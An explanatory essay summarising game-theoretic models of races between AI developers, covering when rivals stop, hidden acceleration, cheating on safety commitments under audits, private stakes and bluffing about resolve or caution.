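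In both papers, competitors choose their safety levels simultaneously. With better information, they learn how strong a rival is, but they can't see a rival hold back and then respond to that restraint. The case for openness is much stronger when they can.

### Stopping when rivals notice at once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two identical firms that advance at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, which it can do only once. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

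If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a latest date by which both will have stopped. A firm that is level with its rival, and believes the rival will advance no further, can raise its profit by continuing alone, but doing so exposes it to disaster. The latest date is when the rate of disaster rises to equal the growth rate of profit.

By then, a firm that sees its rival stop has no reason to continue. The rival knows this, so it can stop without fear of being left behind. Neither firm would gain if both raced on, since each one's progress would reduce the other's profit and the danger would grow.

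Racing up to this limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress raises its profit at a rate of 30 per cent a year, and taking market share from a level rival adds another 50 points. The rate of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and reaches 80 per cent after about three and a half years, so firms that see each other clearly stop by then at the latest. In one equilibrium, both firms continue until that date, and the chance of a disaster along the way is 78 per cent. If progress didn't win market share, they would stop after one year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

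### Stopping when the news is slow

Suppose instead that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from its rival's research.

The paper's main example begins at a point where both firms would already be better off stopping. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent. The discount rate is 10 per cent. Disaster strikes at a rate of 100 per cent a year, so the chance of disaster within a year of racing is about 63 per cent. If both stop now, each can expect a total worth 10 times its current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times if they race forever. The next table gives the value of stopping first, and the value of racing on until news arrives that the rival has already stopped.

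| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| One year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

When the average delay is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worse than racing forever. Each firm then waits for news that its rival has stopped, and since neither stops first, the race continues until disaster. There is also an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, but nothing leads the firms to it.

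When the delay is shorter, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second, so each may keep racing, waiting for the other to stop. They have little reason to wait long, because with a one-month delay, stopping second is worth only 0.5 more than stopping first, and another month of joint racing lowers each firm's payoff by about as much.

A limit of 15 years sounds generous, but it depends on the firms' patience. The general formula for the longest tolerable average delay is

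(h − a + b)/(r · a)

where h is the rate of disaster, a the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, b the loss from its rival's, and r the discount rate. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, the limit in the example falls to three years.

The paper assumes identical firms, so it doesn't cover the case where one is keener to win. But its formula uses only a firm's own figures, which suggests it can be applied to each firm separately. If one firm's progress raised its profit at only 25 per cent a year, that firm would be willing to stop first at any average delay up to 40 years. The race would then continue forever only if the less eager firm also refused to stop.

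### Why faster news can first hurt and then help

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped, its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either firm might be a reckless type that never stops. Trust is the probability that a rival isn't reckless.

With an average delay of two years, the example has three zones:

- **Below about 9 per cent trust**, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
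- **Between 9 and 17 per cent**, two sensible firms may both stop immediately or may both race forever. Either is an equilibrium.
- **Above 17 per cent**, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out, which limits how often sensible firms race forever. At 30 per cent trust, the chance that two sensible firms do so is at most 24 per cent, and at 50 per cent trust it is at most 4 per cent.

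Faster news moves the zones because the race can end in two ways. The firms can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow.

Stopping together fails if a firm prefers to keep racing for a while to check that its rival has really stopped. A firm loses little by checking when it can learn quickly what its rival is doing, so faster news makes this temptation stronger. But faster news helps when one firm stops first, because that works only if the rival finds out soon.

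At trust of about 8 per cent, stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, checking is too tempting and stopping first still puts a firm at too great a disadvantage, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, stopping first begins to work, but even with instant news, two sensible firms might still race forever up to 30 per cent of the time.

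These trust levels are very low because racing in the example is close to suicidal, so a firm has good reason to stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival will follow. If the rate of disaster were 55 per cent a year and the discount rate 30 per cent, instant news would rule out certain disaster only if each firm thought its rival was at least 31 per cent likely to be sensible.

An evaluator inside a company would probably notice a halt within weeks, which is fast enough to fall in the example's helpful range. The harmful middle range is a more realistic worry for governments that rely on intelligence about each other's projects. Modestly better spying could undermine a joint halt without making it safe to halt first.

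### Hiding a burst of speed

A developer can also conceal that it has sped up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can agree to advance no faster than safety does. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag, so a firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen during that lag. Its rival then races too, but the firm that broke the agreement keeps its lead.

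Whether the agreement survives depends on the lag and on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's profit grows at 40 per cent a year with its own progress and falls at 20 per cent with its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, the discount rate is 25 per cent, and racing ahead of safety carries a constant yearly risk. The paper's formula then gives the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating:

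| Yearly risk while racing | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None is short enough |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Judging by Anthropic's three unreleased models, outsiders may be some months behind the best internal systems. In this example, a lag that long would break the agreement only if the risk were barely high enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

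But the model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until deployment. A real developer can use an unreleased system to build the next one, which makes secret progress more valuable and possibly more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

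### Cheating that rivals see and auditors miss

Developers might also promise safety work and then skip it. The closest economic research concerns doping in sport. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) models and tests a Tullock contest in which competitors can break the rules.

Each of two teams has a contestant, who makes the effort, and a manager, who only shares the prize. On each team, the contestant and manager both say whether they want to cheat, and chance decides whose choice the team follows. Cheating makes each unit of effort count for more. Before choosing how much effort to make, each contestant sees whether the other team has cheated, but an audit catches cheating only some of the time.

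The model's formulas also apply to single competitors. Suppose two developers each have a stake of 100 and cheating doubles the effect of effort. Cheating is worth 19.4 to a developer whose rival is honest and 13.9 to one whose rival also cheats. If the expected fine is between these figures, one developer cheats and the other doesn't. If it is lower, both cheat and neither gains an advantage. If audits catch one cheat in four, the fine would have to be at least 78 to deter both developers.

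Unequal stakes, which the paper doesn't consider, make cheating less attractive. With stakes of 100 and 25 and an honest rival, cheating is worth 15 to the favourite and 1.8 to the underdog. The underdog remains unlikely to win even when the effect of its effort is doubled.

The experiment tested whether fining the manager as well as the contestant reduces cheating. In the four main groups, 248 people played 20 rounds for a prize of 90, with two-thirds going to the contestant. Audits caught a quarter of cheats. The table compares predicted and actual shares of decisions to cheat.

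| Fine | Contestant pays: predicted | Contestant pays: actual | Both pay: predicted | Both pay: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50% | 61% | 25% | 53% |
| 55 | 50% | 62% | 75% | 62% |

Sharing the fine was predicted to increase cheating when the fine was low, because it would tempt contestants without deterring managers. It didn't, and two extra groups with a fine of only 40 showed no clear increase either. With the high fine, sharing seemed to reduce cheating, but far less than predicted. The reduction in the last ten rounds was about 11 percentage points and only marginally significant.

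Contestants who faced the whole fine had no financial reason to cheat, yet they did so more than 40 per cent of the time. A regulator that set fines for AI developers just high enough to make cheating unprofitable in theory might therefore still see a lot of it.

Cheating in the experiment hurt only the other team, whereas skipped safety work can hurt everyone, including the developer that skipped it. That gives developers an extra reason to be honest, but a fine is useless after a catastrophe. Developers may also notice a rival's skipped safety work less easily than the contestants noticed cheating. An honest developer that can't see it can't adjust its effort to the rival's unfair advantage.

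Wu and Bayer describe a 2011 study by Gilpatric, which found that auditing either all contestants or none deters cheating better than picking individual contestants at random. For AI, that would favour inspecting every major developer at the same time.

### When nobody knows how much a rival wants to win

A developer's stake is harder to see than its technology. Suppose each of two developers is equally likely to have a stake of 100 or 25 and knows only its own. With α = 1 and no safety risk, this case can be solved exactly. A developer with a stake of 100 spends 20.5, halfway between the 25 it would spend against a rival known to have the same stake and the 16 it would spend against one known to have a stake of 25. A developer with a stake of 25 spends 5.1.

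| Actual stakes | Total effort if stakes are known | Total effort if stakes are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 41 |
| 100 and 25 | 20 | 25.6 |
| 25 and 25 | 12.5 | 10.3 |

Hiding developers' stakes from each other encourages restraint when those stakes are equal, but makes developers race harder when the stakes are unequal. In an unequal race, the developer with more at stake can't relax, because its rival might be just as determined, and the one with less at stake doesn't know that it should give up. Average effort over all possible pairings is the same whether stakes are hidden or known.

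Most cases with private stakes have no such neat solution. Gallice, in *An approximate solution to rent-seeking contests with private information*, proposes a rule for players that know only their own stake, V, and the average stake, M. Each assumes that its rivals will spend what they would if everyone had the average stake, then chooses its own best response:

x = ((n − 1)/n) · √(V · M) − ((n − 1)/n)² · M

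Here n is the number of developers. If the formula gives a negative number, the developer stays out. With one rival, a developer competes only if its stake is more than a quarter of the average. With two rivals the threshold rises to 44 per cent of the average, and with nine it is 81 per cent.

Two developers with stakes of 20 in a field where the average stake is 100 would therefore both stay out, because each would wrongly expect the other to spend 25. If they knew each other's stakes, both would compete, so overestimating a rival's effort can prevent a race as well as start one.

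Gallice reports that the rule comes within 5 per cent of the best level of spending in the cases tested. The rule is less accurate when stakes vary as widely as in the table above, where it gives 23.9 and 4.1 instead of 20.5 and 5.1. It also assumes that every rival takes part, which becomes doubtful when there are many rivals.

### Bluffing about resolve and caution

If rivals can't see a developer's stake, the developer may try to mislead them about it. None of these papers models such a bluff, but we can use the standard contest model to identify which developers would want to try one, if we generously assume that the rival fully believes it.

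With stakes of 100 and 25, a favourite that convinced the underdog its stake was 200 would reduce the underdog's effort from 4 to 2.5 and raise its own expected gain from 64 to 71. The underdog has the opposite incentive, to understate its stake. If it claimed a stake of 50, the favourite would work harder, and the underdog's expected gain would fall from 1 to less than 0.1. If it claimed 10, the favourite would work less hard, and the underdog's expected gain would rise to 4.5. Exaggerating would give the underdog a higher expected gain than telling the truth only if it claimed a stake of more than 400, 16 times its true stake.

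The Soviet missile bluff, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, went wrong in much this way. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev announced that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States rapidly built up its own missile force. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40, a number that grew to more than a thousand by 1965.

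Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have deterred the build-up if it had backed its claim with proof. But the United States was richer and at least as determined, so the contest model suggests that a more convincing bluff might only have made it work harder.

When developers divide a fixed budget between speed and safety, even a favourite has little reason to exaggerate its resolve, because a rival that expects it to go faster will speed up too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same response in states that differ in how much they fear a disaster. A careful state cuts its own safety when it faces a less careful one. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game, a reputation for never stopping is also useless, because the best reply to a reckless rival is to keep racing.

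When effort is hidden, a developer benefits from looking cautious. In the fixed-budget illustration, two developers with no disaster loss each put 33 per cent of their budget into speed. Suppose one convinces the other that its own loss-to-stake ratio is 3. The deceived developer cuts its speed share to 28 per cent, and the deceiver does best at 32 per cent. The deceiver's expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.36, and the chance of disaster falls from 33 to 30 per cent.

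Bold and cautious developers both gain from seeming cautious, so a rival has little reason to believe either of them. Statements about safety are weak evidence of caution unless they come with a sacrifice that a bold developer wouldn't make. The same incentive gives developers a reason to look slower than they are. The gap METR found between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report is consistent with this, though ordinary commercial secrecy could explain it just as well.
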